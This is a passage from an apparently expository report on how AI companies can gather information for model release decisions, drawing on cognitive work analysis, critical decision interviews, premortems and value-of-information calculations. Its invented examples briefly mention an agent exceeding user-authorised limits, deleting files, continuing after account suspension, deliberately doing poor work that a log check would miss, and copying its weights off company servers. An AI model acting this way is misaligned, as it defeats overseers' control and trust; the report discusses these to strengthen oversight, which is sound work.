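Suppose the company has a rule that it may release any model scoring below a certain threshold on the hacking test. The team gathers the facts at step 2, sees that the agent's score is below the threshold, and goes straight to releasing it at step 8. The analyst marks this shortcut on the diagram with a line from "score below threshold" to "release". The shortcut skips steps 3 to 7, where people would have asked about the version, the thief and the reviewers.

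Shortcuts are a normal part of a decision ladder, and experienced people routinely take them. Naikar describes this behaviour as rule-based, meaning that a familiar cue sets off a familiar response, as a red traffic light does for a driver. When a company makes a small change to a model it knows well, the threshold rule saves time and may lead to just as good a decision. With a new kind of model, the same cue can mean something different. For example, the company may have set its threshold for a chatbot, which could at worst advise a criminal on an attack, whereas an agent with the same score can carry out the attack itself.

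The analyst therefore asks what would have to be true for the shortcut to be safe. The tested version must be the one the firms will get, the testers must have given it the tools and time that a customer could, and the threshold must suit the kind of access offered. Someone who simply follows the rule has no reason to ask about these conditions, so they are likely to be unperceived needs. The release manager could probably confirm all three in an afternoon.

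Real policies contain milder versions of this shortcut. When test results do not indicate that a model needs safeguards against severe harm, OpenAI's safety group receives no Safeguards Report and so has less evidence about the model's protections.

### Do people handle surprises better with this information?

Most of the experimental evidence comes from control rooms. In ecological interface design, engineers use an abstraction hierarchy to decide what to show on an operator's screen, then choose graphics that are easy to take in. A conventional screen might show a diagram of pipes and pumps with a reading beside each one. An ecological screen also shows how these readings relate to the plant's purposes, for example by comparing the energy entering a section with the energy leaving it.

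*Ecological Interface Design and Fault Management Performance* reports a six-month experiment in which participants ran a simulated heating and water-flow process with either an ecological display or a conventional one. They had to start the process up, shut it down, and deal with routine and unusual faults. People with the ecological display generally detected faults faster, diagnosed them more accurately, and compensated for them sooner. There were also large differences between individuals.

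*Providing Operator Support during Monitoring for Unanticipated Events through Ecological Interface Design* (Lau, Jamieson and colleagues, 2008) describes a more realistic test in a simulator of a 1,200-megawatt nuclear plant. Six crews of licensed operators from an identical plant each worked through six scenarios, using three types of display: a computerised version of the plant's original panels, an improved version of it, and an ecological display. Operators could solve the problem by following plant procedures in three of the scenarios, but the procedures did not help in the others. Each scenario had a detection phase of five to ten minutes, before the first alarm, and a mitigation phase of 30 to 40 minutes. An expert watched the operators and gave them up to three points for each action on a list that experts had drawn up beforehand.

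After adjusting for workload, Lau and colleagues found that the ecological display had a marked advantage only in detecting problems that the procedures did not cover. The combined effect of display, scenario and phase explained 12% of the variation in performance (p = 0.02). Averaged over all the situations, the type of display made no significant difference (p = 0.41). The researchers had expected the ecological display to help operators fix unfamiliar problems too. They suggest it did not because fixing a problem involves more routine work than finding it, and because the controls were the same on all three displays.

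Only six crews took part, and the expert who scored them presumably knew which display they were using. The ecological display also covered only the turbine side of the plant. Still, it helped operators notice unforeseen problems before any alarm went off, which is the part of their job that most resembles finding an unperceived need.

Naikar cites two sets of experiments in which people did better with ecological information than with conventional information, even when researchers presented both as plain text and numbers. The benefit therefore didn't come only from the graphics, which matters because an executive reads a release report without a control-room screen. In other experiments, performance improved when researchers added information from the higher levels of the hierarchy and when they grouped information by its means-ends links. This suggests that a release report should present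 the detection time next to the harm it is meant to limit, instead of in a separate chapter on monitoring.

Naikar finds that ecological displays tend to help with complex or unusual tasks and do no harm on simple ones. She lists ten sets of studies with positive results. Five come from process control, and the others from medicine, aviation, military command, computer networks and information retrieval, with only one or two experiments in each. She chose them as representative examples, so the list does not show how often such displays failed to help. *Ecological Interface Design for Petrochemical Process Control* (Jamieson, 2007) reports another realistic test, with professional operators in a full-scale petrochemical simulator. Lau and colleagues write that the test confirmed many of the laboratory findings.

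These experiments show that information chosen with an abstraction hierarchy can help operators with unfamiliar faults. None of them involved a group of executives who had weeks to decide. It is reasonable to guess that such information also helps people decide whether to release an AI model, but nobody seems to have tested this.

### The cost of the analysis

Naikar, who supports the method, says it is hard to learn and to do well, and that this has held back its use. A company three weeks from a launch may reasonably doubt that it has time for a full analysis.

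The effort an analysis takes depends largely on how the analyst gathers information. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, applied a related method, System Theoretic Process Analysis, to three AI systems. For software that warns doctors of infections in premature babies, the lead author had one preliminary meeting with the developers and relied mainly on a published article. For an automatic insulin system, she met two researchers every month for eight months. An analyst inside an AI company would have easier access to people and documents, but many more of them to consult.

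The analyst could reuse the upper levels of the hierarchy for each release and check what has changed below them, because purposes and functions change slowly. Next year's agent, for example, will still need someone to notice misuse and stop it. But reuse brings back some of the danger of a checklist, because people may stop questioning a hierarchy they have used several times.

### Dependence on the analyst

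The analyst has to decide which purposes to include and where the system ends. If the analyst in the example had left out the clients, nobody would have asked whether the clients could repair their networks fast enough. Naikar first wrote her instructions for work domain analysis as a series of steps, then replaced them with questions to consider in any order, because experienced analysts do not work in a fixed sequence. The questions are probably closer to what good analysts do, but they make an analysis harder to repeat. McIlroy and Stanton (2015) reviewed more than two decades of ecological interface design and also found that people had used it in different ways.

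One response is Applied Cognitive Work Analysis, a streamlined version that Elm, Potter and colleagues published in 2003. The analyst maps the system's goals and functions, lists the decisions people must make about each, lists the information each decision requires, and only then designs the display. Anyone can trace an item on the display back to a decision, and from there to a goal. In a release report, the same rule would let an executive ask which decision a test score is meant to inform. If nobody can name one, the score could be removed, which would also help with the overload that Ackoff complained about.

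This makes an analyst's reasoning easier to check and less dependent on private judgement. But tracing every item on a display will not reveal items the analyst never thought of, so having a second analyst work separately is still worthwhile.

### Physical laws and model behaviour

The most serious doubt is whether a method developed in power plants can work for AI. Water that flows into a tank either stays there or flows out, so a screen that compares the two flows will reveal a leak even if nobody imagined how it could occur. No such law connects a model's training to what it will do with an unfamiliar task. *Ecological Interface Design* (2019), a review of more than thirty years of research, reports strong results where physical laws govern the work, but finds that researchers have largely ignored work that depends on people's intentions.

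Analysts have built hierarchies for work of the second kind. Naikar describes one that Rasmussen and his colleagues made for a hospital, where the purposes included curing patients, doing research and training doctors, under legal, economic and ethical constraints. Its measures of success included patients' suffering and the cost of treatment. The example shows that the levels can describe something other than physics, but it doesn't show that doctors made better decisions because of the hierarchy.

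Naikar's own work deals with another difficulty, that nobody can observe how people use a system before it exists. Her team used cognitive work analysis to design the crew for an Australian surveillance aircraft of a type that had not yet been built anywhere. Other methods depended on watching people work or writing down their tasks in full, and neither was possible. Experts judged the resulting design better than the alternatives they had considered, and the air force adopted it. The analysis also led the defence department to change the aircraft's specifications before signing a contract, when changes still cost nothing. Naikar acknowledges that no experiment has shown that the design worked or that another method would have done worse.

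An AI agent is a harder case than an aircraft because it makes its own choices. Vicente defined the work domain as independent of any particular worker or automation, and some analysts concluded that automation should stay out of the hierarchy. Naikar includes automation's lasting properties but not its behaviour. Under this approach, the company would record which tools the agent has and which networks it can reach, but not what it will choose to do with them. The hierarchy would show how much depends on those choices, but the company would need evaluations to learn about the choices themselves.

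Much of the example concerns things people can find out by ordinary means, such as who works on Sundays and what happens when someone suspends an account. The analyst can mark the links that depend on the model's behaviour, so that executives can see which conclusions rest on it. Sometimes a company can also create a substitute for a physical law. For example, the agent and the network equipment each record the connections the agent makes, and if the two records don't match, something is wrong, whatever the cause. This check would work only for behaviour that leaves a trace in both records, so it would miss an agent that did poor work on purpose.

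### Uses in AI so far

A brief search of one large preprint archive found no study that applies cognitive work analysis to an AI developer's release decisions. Such a study may exist elsewhere, and a company could have done one without publishing it.

The closest use is by an organisation that wants to adopt AI. In *Sociotechnical System Perspective on Artificial Intelligence Implementation for a Modern Intelligence System*, Oosthuizen and van't Wout propose using cognitive work analysis to plan how military intelligence staff will work with AI tools. They had seen staff receive a new information-sharing system without such a plan, restrict the flow of information to fit their existing procedures, and lose some of the benefit. The paper is about how to use a tool after acquiring it, and covers little about whether its developer should have released it.

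Rismani and colleagues applied the neighbouring method to AI, with somewhat encouraging results. Analysts identify the losses that people want to avoid, diagram who or what controls each part of the system, and look for actions that could lead to a loss. They then look for causes, including missing feedback, which is much like a link without a measurement. The main concepts and steps carried over to AI, but the researchers had to adapt them to systems whose workings are hard to see and whose outputs are complex. The difficulties differed between a simple statistical model and one that generates images.

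*Safety Cases* comes closest to the release decision. Developers start with the claim that the system will not cause a catastrophe and break it into narrower ones, such as that the model will not copy its weights off the company's servers, until evidence can support each one. This resembles tracing a purpose down a hierarchy, and a company that already writes safety cases would have much of the material for such a hierarchy. But a safety case starts from outcomes to avoid, so its writers would have less reason to ask whether the clients can fix their networks as fast as the agent finds security holes.

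## What can interviews about past decisions reveal?

The hierarchy in the security-firm example shows that the company needs to know its detection time, but not what would make an experienced person suspect that a detection figure was wrong. People learn this sort of thing by making decisions and seeing how they turn out, and they rarely write it down. Cognitive task analysis is a set of interview and observation methods for finding out what experienced people notice, judge and decide.

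Cognitive task analysts look for the difficult decisions in a job, the cues people rely on, the inferences they draw and what confuses them, as Klein (1993) explains in *Naturalistic Decision Making*. An ordinary task analysis instead lists the steps of the job and the signs that each step is complete. Cognitive task analysts save time by skipping most of the job's routine parts.

*Protocols for Cognitive Task Analysis* (Hoffman, 2005) describes a weather forecaster who predicted when fog would lift by looking towards the city centre and counting the floors she could see. If she could not see the tenth floor by 10 a.m., she expected pilots to stay on the ground until after lunch. An analyst who read only the official procedures would not have found this rule. People who test AI models probably have similar rules.

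### The critical decision method

In the critical decision method, an interviewer takes an experienced person through one hard decision several times. The psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues Roberta Calderwood and Anne Clinton-Cirocco developed it with fire commanders, according to *Critical Decision Method*, a page on Klein's website. Their early study for the U.S. Army Research Institute covered 26 firefighters with an average of 23 years' experience. Each described an unusual fire, usually from the previous year, that had demanded expertise.

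*Cognitive Engineering Toolkit* (Dominguez, Bonaceto and colleagues, 2020) divides the interview into four passes. In another invented example, an analyst uses them to interview the AI company's head of safety about a coding agent whose release she delayed for a week last spring.

On the first pass she tells the story from beginning to end. The tests went well, a tester raised a concern two days before the launch, she asked for a delay, and the engineers fixed a fault.

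On the second pass, she and the analyst build a timeline and mark each point at which she made a choice or came to see the situation differently. On Monday she received a report with a pass rate of 98%. On Wednesday afternoon a tester asked her whether it counted as a failure if the agent finished its task but also deleted some old files. That evening she read forty records of what the agent had done, which she had left out of her first account. On Thursday she asked for the delay.

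In the third pass, which is the longest, the analyst asks her at each point on the timeline what information she used, where she got it and what she was trying to achieve. When the analyst asks why the tester's question sent her to the records, she describes a rule she has followed for years without mentioning it to anyone. She explains that when testers have to ask what counts as a failure, the agent has usually done something that the scoring rules did not anticipate, so she stops trusting the pass rate.

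On the last pass, the analyst changes the facts and asks what the head of safety would have done if the tester had been on holiday. She would have launched on time, because nothing in Monday's report would have made her read the records. The analyst can now write an information requirement: whoever approves an agent's release must first see the cases that testers found hard to score. Neither the chief executive nor the head of safety had ever asked for these cases, although the head of safety had acted on one.

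Dominguez and colleagues allow 90 minutes to two hours or more for such an interview. They suggest a break after the second pass, so the interviewer can tidy the timeline and choose questions for the third.

Intelligence analysts, much like safety teams, weigh incomplete evidence for somebody else's decision. For *An analysis of expertise in intelligence analysis to support the design*, Hepenstal, Zhang and colleagues interviewed six defence analysts using the critical decision method. Four said they relied on colleagues to challenge their conclusions. The analysts also read many routine reports, which taught them what was normal and so helped them spot anything odd. Hepenstal and colleagues warn that software that extracts the facts from these reports could save time but leave analysts less able to notice what is unusual or missing. An AI company takes the same risk if it has a model summarise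 its test records and nobody reads the originals.

### Goal-directed task analysis

In July 1988 the American warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. Several crew members had announced that the aircraft was descending when it was climbing. Every workstation had the correct altitude, but only as a four-digit number on a crowded side display. Klein cites estimates that someone would have had to stare at the number for five to ten seconds to see whether it was rising or falling.

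The Vincennes crew had the data but could not easily see what it meant. Goal-directed task analysis addresses this problem by listing information at three levels: what someone must perceive, what they must understand from it, and what they must predict. For the crew, these might have been the aircraft's altitude, whether it was climbing, and where it would be a minute later.

Mica Endsley, who developed the method, describes it with Debra Jones in Hoffman's guide. The analyst interviews experts one at a time about their goals, and usually finds one overall goal with three to six main goals under it. Under each goal, the analyst lists the questions someone must answer to achieve it, and under each question, the information that would answer it. The experts then correct the draft chart one part at a time, because seeing it whole tends to overwhelm them.

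Jones and Endsley tell analysts to record what people would ideally like to know, even if nobody can supply it yet. Otherwise the chart will contain only information that existing tools produce. This rule guards against the habit Taylor saw among library users, who limited their questions to what they thought they could get.

The questions should also require more than a yes or no. Jones and Endsley break this rule in an example where an army intelligence officer asks "Can I safely deploy my assets?", but it is a good rule for questions about AI agents. When an executive must decide whether an agent stays within what users authorised, the answer for most agents is "not always". The table breaks this yes-or-no question into three questions for the agent that the fifty security firms will use.

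| Question | What to perceive | What to understand | What to predict |
|---|---|---|---|
| What have the users authorised? | Their instructions, account settings and lists of permitted networks | Where the instructions are unclear or conflict with the settings | Which actions users would object to afterwards |
| How does the agent exceed its authority, and how often? | The commands it ran and the networks it reached in tests | Whether it misread a limit or worked around one it had recognised | How many times a week it would do so at fifty firms |
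| What happens when it does? | Alarms, and the time at which someone stopped the agent | What share of the cases nobody noticed | How much damage it could do before someone stopped it on a Sunday |

Testers can easily forget the first question because they write their own instructions and know what they meant. A security firm's client may have a much vaguer idea of what it has agreed to.

The last column often matters most to an executive. Suppose the agent exceeded its authority in two of 1,000 test tasks. If the firms give it 5,000 tasks a week, and these resemble the tests, the company should expect about ten such cases a week. Someone comfortable with a rate of 0.2% may be much less comfortable with ten cases a week, though both figures describe the same finding. The estimate is also imprecise because it rests on only two cases. A standard 95% confidence interval runs from about one case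 a week to 36.

A complete chart does not show which entries would change the decision. Klein thinks the crew of the Vincennes would probably have fired even if they had seen the airliner climbing, because the plane kept approaching and did not respond to radio warnings. The altitude trend clearly belonged on the ship's display, but showing it might not have saved the passengers.

### Decision requirements tables

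After several interviews, an analyst has hours of stories, more than a chief executive is likely to read. The analyst can condense them into a decision requirements table, with a row for each difficult decision. Dominguez and colleagues suggest recording what makes the decision hard, how people make it now, which cues they use and what might help. They ask about errors separately, in a simulation interview, where experts work through a scenario and say what a less experienced person would get wrong. An analyst can add those answers to the table as another column.

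| Decision | Why it is hard | Useful cues | Common error | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How far to trust a pass rate | The scoring rules are older than the agent | Testers ask what counts as a failure | Assuming that a high rate covers behaviour nobody scored | A sample of the cases that were hard to score |
| Whether to delay over a late concern | The company knows what a delay costs but can only guess the cost of a bad launch | Several people describe the same problem in different words | Demanding proof that nobody could produce in two days | An estimate of what an extra week could reveal |

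The column of errors is probably the best place to look for needs that decision-makers don't perceive. Someone who takes the pass rate at face value has no reason to ask for the cases behind it. The second error also occurred before the Challenger launch, when the engineers had one evening to make their case.

### The premortem

Interviews can cover only past failures, but a team can examine a possible future failure by pretending it has already happened. Klein popularised this exercise as the premortem in a 2007 article in *Harvard Business Review*. The leader tells the team that the project has failed badly. Team members spend a few minutes writing down reasons for the failure, then read them out in turn. The team then looks for ways to strengthen the plan.

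In a premortem before the release to the fifty firms, the leader might ask the team to imagine that six months have passed and the company has had to withdraw the agent, and to write down why. The security engineer writes that someone stole a password. A member of the monitoring team writes that the alarm went off on a Sunday. Both have known about these weaknesses for months, but nobody had asked them, and raising doubts just before a launch can look disloyal. It is easier to raise them in a premortem because the leader has asked everyone for reasons the release might fail.

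In experiments published in 1989, Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington asked people to explain hypothetical events, then looked at the number and kind of reasons they gave. People gave more reasons, and more concrete ones, when told that the outcome was certain. Whether the event lay in the past or the future made little difference. The experiments did not measure whether the reasons were correct, but Klein's article cites them as showing that people who imagine an event has already happened become 30% better at correctly identifying reasons for future outcomes. Many management guides repeat the figure.

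This still gives some support to the exercise. The leader should say that the release has failed, since asking what might go wrong leaves the outcome uncertain. But a longer list may just contain more bad ideas. In a later experiment, Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) found that a premortem lowered people's confidence in a plan for a flu epidemic more than other ways of criticising it. Lower confidence is useful only if people had been too confident in the plan. A company should therefore treat a premortem's results as suggestions to check, which would be easy to do for the stolen password.

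### Evidence on yield and reliability

Some of the best evidence that these interviews find new information comes from intensive care for newborn babies. Crandall and Getchell-Reiter (1993) used the critical decision method to ask experienced nurses how they recognised babies who were developing dangerous infections. The nurses described 70 cues, 25 of which were not in the medical literature of the time. These nurses had a record of noticing sick babies early, which supports the new cues but does not prove that each one is reliable.

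Militello (2026), in *The Design, Development, and Application of Cognitive Task Analysis Methods*, describes hospital training that taught doctors to recognise sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, in children. Her team based the training partly on similar interviews, and she writes that it improved both recognition and patients' outcomes. It is hard to say how much of the improvement came from the interviews, and Militello is assessing her own work.

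Reliability is harder to establish. Analysts usually sort interview statements into categories, and Hoffman writes that researchers typically look for at least 85% agreement between two people who do this separately. He cites a 1998 article on the critical decision method that he wrote with Beth Crandall and Nigel Shadbolt. The 85% is a target, and two people who meet it may have agreed partly by chance. If there are two equally common categories, two people who guess will agree half the time, so 85% agreement is only 70% of the way from chance to perfect agreement. Dominguez and colleagues recommend a statistic called kappa, which corrects for chance agreement.

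Agreement of this kind also does not show whether the expert remembered the event correctly, or whether another interviewer would have heard the same story. Hepenstal and colleagues had one interviewer and one person sorting the statements, so they could not measure agreement. They did send each analyst a diagram of what he or she had said, to check for accuracy. An AI company could easily do the same.

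Six prominent practitioners, including Endsley, Hoffman, Klein and Militello, discussed the quality of cognitive task analysis at a conference in 2014. In their summary of the panel, Bisantz, Endsley and colleagues (2014) acknowledge that there was little guidance on how to do such an analysis well or judge someone else's. An executive who hires an analyst therefore has few ways to judge the work other than checking individual findings.

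### Hindsight, and a shortage of experts

People remember a decision differently once they know how it turned out. In experiments published in 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff told some participants how a historical episode had ended. These participants judged that ending more likely than the others did, and tended to think they would have expected it without being told.

The head of safety may remember the tester's question as a clear warning because the fault turned out to be real. Perhaps testers asked similar questions before a dozen other launches, and she forgot them because nothing went wrong. If so, the question is a much weaker sign of a fault than she thinks. The analyst can check the messages she sent that week, and should also ask about launches that went smoothly. This takes longer than collecting memorable stories, but without it a company may base its release process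 on a coincidence.

Experience with release decisions is also scarce. Klein's firefighters had an average of 23 years' experience, while an executive at an AI company may have approved only a handful of major releases. The executive also may not know how some of those decisions turned out, whereas a fire commander usually learns by morning whether the plan worked. In *Knowledge Elicitation of Recognition-Primed Decision Making*, Klein and MacGregor (1988) warn that organisations often mistake rank or years of service for expertise, and that senior people may be too busy for long interviews. The analyst may learn more from an evaluator who has tested thirty models than from an executive who has approved five. The evaluator will know a lot about misleading scores, but less about how to weigh them against a competitor's launch.

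Even a real expert may have seen nothing like the next model. The forecaster's rule works because fog behaves much the same from year to year, but an evaluator's rule about chatbots may fail with agents. *Choice and Consequence*, a study based on critical decision interviews with members of the US armed forces, argues that many critical incidents resemble nothing in the past, so people cannot draw on experience. The study used the interviews to examine how people choose, or fail to choose, when every option looks bad. Knowledge of how people make such choices could apply to a new model even where particular cues do not.

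To help design work that does not exist yet, Militello recommends combining interviews about the past with other methods, and she reports success with this in military and space operations. A simpler option is the simulation interview. An analyst could give several people the same written scenario, in which an agent has an ability that no released model has had, and ask each of them separately what they think is happening, why they think so and how else they might read it. Dominguez and colleagues recommend at least three or four participants. Hypothetical answers are weaker evidence than past actions, but hindsight cannot distort them because nobody knows how the scenario ends.

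### Interviews compared with work analysis

Cognitive work analysis would probably not have uncovered the head of safety's rule. An abstraction hierarchy could include the link between testing the agent and keeping it within its limits, and the analyst would have found a 98% pass rate associated with it. Only someone who had relied on such figures and been wrong could say when to distrust them. Interviews are also better at finding the unofficial ways people get information, such as a chat with a tester on a Wednesday afternoon. A company could accidentally end these when it reorganises.

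On the other hand, nobody at the company had ever suspended an account while an agent was running, so no interview about past decisions would have revealed that the agent might keep working. The analyst found that gap by asking whether suspension would achieve its purpose. Interviewees also cannot describe decisions they never noticed. The managers in Ackoff's example went twenty years without asking whether to make a part or buy it, so they would have had no such decision to describe. Goal-directed task analysis has a better chance of finding such a decision because it starts from goals, but it still depends on someone mentioning the goal.

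The methods also take different amounts of time. Dominguez and colleagues estimate that a cognitive work analysis of a complex field takes three months to a year, and a full goal-directed analysis about a month. A decision requirements table takes several people one or two weeks after the interviews are over. A company three weeks from a launch could therefore manage a few interviews, a short table and a premortem, but it would have to start the work analysis well before it had a model to release. A later section considers how to combine the two approaches.

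## Which findings are worth having before a release?

An analyst who has drawn a hierarchy and held a few interviews may have forty questions for a company that has time to answer five. Uncertainty alone is not a good enough reason to choose a question. For example, nobody at the company may know how well the agent works in Icelandic, but the company doesn't need to find out if all fifty security firms work in English.

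The value of information is how much a finding improves the expected result of a decision. Ronald Howard set out the idea in *Information Value Theory* (1966), objecting that Claude Shannon's theory of information measures how much uncertainty a message removes but not what is at stake. In Howard's example, a company bids for a contract without knowing its own costs or the lowest competing bid. With the ranges he chose, learning the competing bid is worth 27 times as much as learning the costs.

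### The calculation

The analyst lists the options *a* and the possible states of the world *s*, then gives each state a probability P(s) and each option a value U(a, s) for how well it would turn out in each state. Σ means adding up over all the cases, and max means taking the best option.

If the decision-maker could learn the true state for certain before choosing, that would be worth:

Σₛ P(s) · maxₐ U(a, s) − maxₐ Σₛ P(s) · U(a, s)

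In the term before the minus sign, she picks the best option for each state, and the analyst averages the results. In the term after it, she has to pick one option for all the states because she does not know which is true.

Real tests make mistakes. If *r* is a test result and P(s | r) is the probability of a state once she has seen that result, the test is worth:

Σᵣ P(r) · maxₐ Σₛ P(s | r) · U(a, s) − maxₐ Σₛ P(s) · U(a, s)

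The expected value of learning a result is zero when the same option is best after every possible result. It is never negative, because the decision-maker can always ignore the result, and it never exceeds the value of perfect information.

### An invented release

Suppose a company thinks there is a 5% chance that its new model is dangerous. Releasing a safe model is worth 10 and releasing a dangerous one is worth −100. Holding the model back is worth 2 either way, because staff can still use it. Without further evidence, releasing the model is worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5 on average, which is more than 2, so the company should release it.

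With perfect information, the company would release the model if it were safe and hold it back if it were dangerous, for an expected value of 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 2 = 9.6. Perfect information therefore adds 5.1. A test that would cost the company 6, including the cost of the delay, is not worth running, however accurate it is.

Now take a fairly accurate test, which catches 80% of dangerous models and raises a false alarm on 10% of safe ones.

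1. The chance of an alarm is 0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.10 = 0.135.
2. After an alarm, the chance that the model is dangerous is 0.04 ÷ 0.135, or about 30%. A release would now be worth −22.6, so the company holds back and gets 2.
3. If there is no alarm, the chance of danger falls to 0.01 ÷ 0.865, or about 1.2%. A release is worth 8.73, so the company releases.
4. On average, the company gets 0.135 × 2 + 0.865 × 8.73 = 7.82, which is 3.32 more than it would get without the test.

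A weak test catches 30% of dangerous models and raises a false alarm on 25% of safe ones. An alarm raises the chance of danger only to 5.9%, so releasing is still worth 3.47, compared with 2 for holding back. Without an alarm, the chance is 4.7% and releasing is worth 4.85. The company releases either way, so the test adds nothing to the decision, though the chief executive might well feel better informed after reading the result in the release report.

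With these payoffs, release is the better choice as long as the chance of danger is below about 7.3%. A single weak test never raises it above that threshold, but several together might. If the company ran three with independent errors and all three raised an alarm, the chance would reach 8.3%. The three together are worth almost nothing (about 0.02), but the analyst still cannot value each test entirely by itself.

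### When the harm estimate changes

The −100 is the least certain number in the example. The table shows how the results change as it varies, and adds a sensitive test that catches 95% of dangerous models but also wrongly flags 30% of safe ones.

| Harm from a dangerous release | Best choice without evidence | Perfect information adds | Accurate test adds | Sensitive test adds | Weak test adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
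| 10 | Release | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | Release | 5.1 | 3.32 | 2.57 | 0 |
| 150 | Either | 7.6 | 5.32 | 4.94 | 0.38 |
| 500 | Hold back | 7.6 | 1.82 | 4.07 | 0 |
| 1,000 | Hold back | 7.6 | 0 | 2.82 | 0 |

The three tests are worth most when releasing the model and holding it back look about equally good, and even the weak test is worth a little then. If the harm is 1,000, the accurate test is useless, because the 1.2% chance of danger that remains after a good result is still too high, so the company would hold back whatever the result. With the same rate of false alarms, the test would have to catch at least 87% of dangerous models to change the decision.

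The accurate test is better than the sensitive one at a harm of 100 and worse at 500, so the better test depends on how large the harm would be. The mathematician David Blackwell showed in the early 1950s that test A is at least as good as test B for every decision only if B's results are equivalent to A's with noise added.

The top row may be the most worrying, because a company might arrive at a harm of 10 by counting its own losses but not those of the people the model hurts. It would then conclude, correctly by its own figures, that none of these tests is worth running.

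### Can anyone put a number on a catastrophe?

Economists studying climate change have argued about how to weigh extreme outcomes. In 2009 Martin Weitzman showed that if such outcomes are likely enough, the expected loss can grow without limit, so the result of the analysis depends mostly on how the analyst treats the worst cases. William Nordhaus replied that this happens only under special assumptions. An AI company has the same difficulty and much less data, and if it allows for an unlimited loss at any probability above zero, it will never release anything.

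Regulators face a version of this problem when they decide how much testing to require. In *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026) draw on workshops the European Commission's AI Office held about evaluations under EU law. They want regulators to weigh an evaluation's informational value against its burden, but acknowledge that nobody yet has a good method for doing so. They write that some of the weighing will always be a judgement about values.

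Rough estimates can still be useful, because people often need to agree only on whether a number is above or below a threshold. The accurate test has some value for any harm between 17 and 682, so two executives whose estimates of the harm differ by a factor of forty could both want to run it. When the harm is 100, the best choice changes at a chance of danger of roughly one in 14, so they could discuss whether the chance is above or below that instead of estimating it exactly.

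The probability of danger can matter even more than the harm. If it were 1% instead of 5%, the accurate test would be worth only 0.02. Someone who wants to launch on time could choose an estimate that makes the test look pointless, so the company should record its estimates, and who made them, before anyone knows how long the test would take.

### Questions missing from the list

The method's main limit is that it assigns value only to questions about states already on the list, so it ranks the needs people perceive without finding any they have missed.

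Suppose the chief executive with the fifty security firms uses the original payoffs. She has considered that firms might misuse the model, and puts the chance of disaster at 5%. She has not considered stolen accounts, which add another 4 percentage points. She therefore values a release at 4.5, but it is worth only 0.1, so she would do better to hold back. If the security engineer mentioned stolen accounts to her, the remark would be worth 1.9. Learning for certain whether a thief would succeed would then be worth another 2.18. Until she heard the remark, she could not have included a test of stolen accounts in her ranking, however carefully she calculated.

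Even a good test of a danger she knows about can leave her worse off. Suppose the harm is 200, so she would hold back without evidence. By her own figures, the accurate test is worth 4.82, and she will release if it raises no alarm. But the test doesn't cover theft. Once the missing 4% is included, her plan is worth −0.74, while holding back was worth 2, so the test leaves her 2.74 worse off by making her confident about the wrong thing.

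Galanis (2015), in *The value of information under unawareness*, proves that information can have negative value for a single decision-maker who is unaware of some possibilities. This happens when the person misreads what changes in their own awareness reveal. Groups can lose from extra information in other ways, which the next section covers.

Quiggin (2016), in *The value of information and the value of awareness*, defines the value of becoming aware of a new possibility and shows that, for a broad class of decisions, this value and the value of information add up to a constant. The more someone would gain from awareness, the less they would gain from information. But only a person who already knows about the possibility can calculate these values, so the chief executive could not use them to find out what she was missing.

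Another proposal is to allow for outcomes nobody has thought of. *Awareness of Unawareness*, by Karni and Vierø, sets out a theory of choice for people who realise that there may be such outcomes. In its simplest form, the analyst adds "something else" to the list and gives it a probability. Nobody has a good way to set that probability, and in the original example the release decision would depend on it. The chief executive should release if she adds 2% to her 5%, but not if she adds 3%. The economist G. L. S. Shackle avoided probabilities in such cases and instead rated how surprising each outcome would be, using ratings that do not have to add up to one. With either method, the analyst still has no specific test to run for "something else".

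Philosophers also disagree about how people should revise their beliefs when they become aware of a new possibility. One natural rule is to change as little as possible. After hearing about stolen accounts, the chief executive would keep the same relative odds of a safe model and one that the firms misuse. Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, argue that rationality does not always require this, since thinking about thieves might reasonably make her less sure about the firms too. De Canson, in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, defends ordinary probability theory and treats new awareness as an ability to draw finer distinctions. On this view, what she used to call a safe release includes two cases, one with a thief and one without. The dispute matters for the theory, but it only concerns how she should revise her beliefs after someone has mentioned the thief.

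*Beyond Uncertainty* (Steele and Stefánsson, 2021) contains a more practical idea. Nobody can foresee what they will become aware of, but people do seem to learn which situations are likely to surprise them. A company could review the serious problems that followed its past releases and count how many anyone had listed beforehand. If people had listed nearly all the problems with chatbots but few of those with agents, the company should spend more of its time on premortems and open-ended testing before it releases the next agent, and prefer a release that it can undo.

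### What people learn from scores

Many of the findings that reach decision-makers are scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with a fixed scoring method. *More than Marketing?* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with 19 people in research, product development and policy. All found benchmarks useful for comparing models. Product and policy staff seldom thought a good score was enough to justify using a model, although a bad one could end a project. One developer had never seen anyone base a launch decision on a benchmark. Another compared a score to body weight, which is useful for tracking one person from week to week but poor for comparing two people.

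People further from the technology have more trouble interpreting scores. *From Values to Benchmarks* (2026) reports interviews with 18 people at the City of Amsterdam, including managers and policymakers. They struggled to tell what a score would mean for their own project. They also said that raw scores would tempt them to pick the top model, even if another did the job equally well and suited the city's values better. Scores can therefore change a decision, possibly for the worse, even when the people deciding don't understand them. Technical training doesn't help much either. In *The Trust Paradox* (2026), five of the eight computer science researchers interviewed had barely heard of the public leaderboards that rank language models.

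Schwartz and Waters (2026) argue in *Real-World AI Evaluation* that benchmarks give useful information to people who build models but not to people who deploy them. For example, a report that a model makes things up 11% of the time rarely specifies 11% of what, for whom and under which conditions. They are promoting their own programme of real-world trials, but their complaint does apply to the chief executive's refusal rate, which was for the wrong version of the model.

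Even people who understand a score may not know what to do with it. Van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026), in *Results-Actionability Gap*, interviewed 19 people building products on other companies' models, and 17 had trouble turning results into action. One asked her team's developers what they would do if the product scored 0.5 on a test of whether its answers stuck to the source documents, and they did not want to say. When she asked whether they would withdraw the product over bad scores, nobody answered. In another interviewee's experience, teams that learned of a problem late in development launched anyway and promised to deal with it afterwards.

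A score doesn't help a team decide whether to launch if the team will launch regardless of the result. These interviews took place in 2024 and 2025 or involved people choosing among finished models, so they are only indirect evidence about executives at a leading AI company, who have formal thresholds and many more specialists. Still, an executive who receives a score without an agreed response to it is in much the same position as that product team.

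### Stating the decision before running the test

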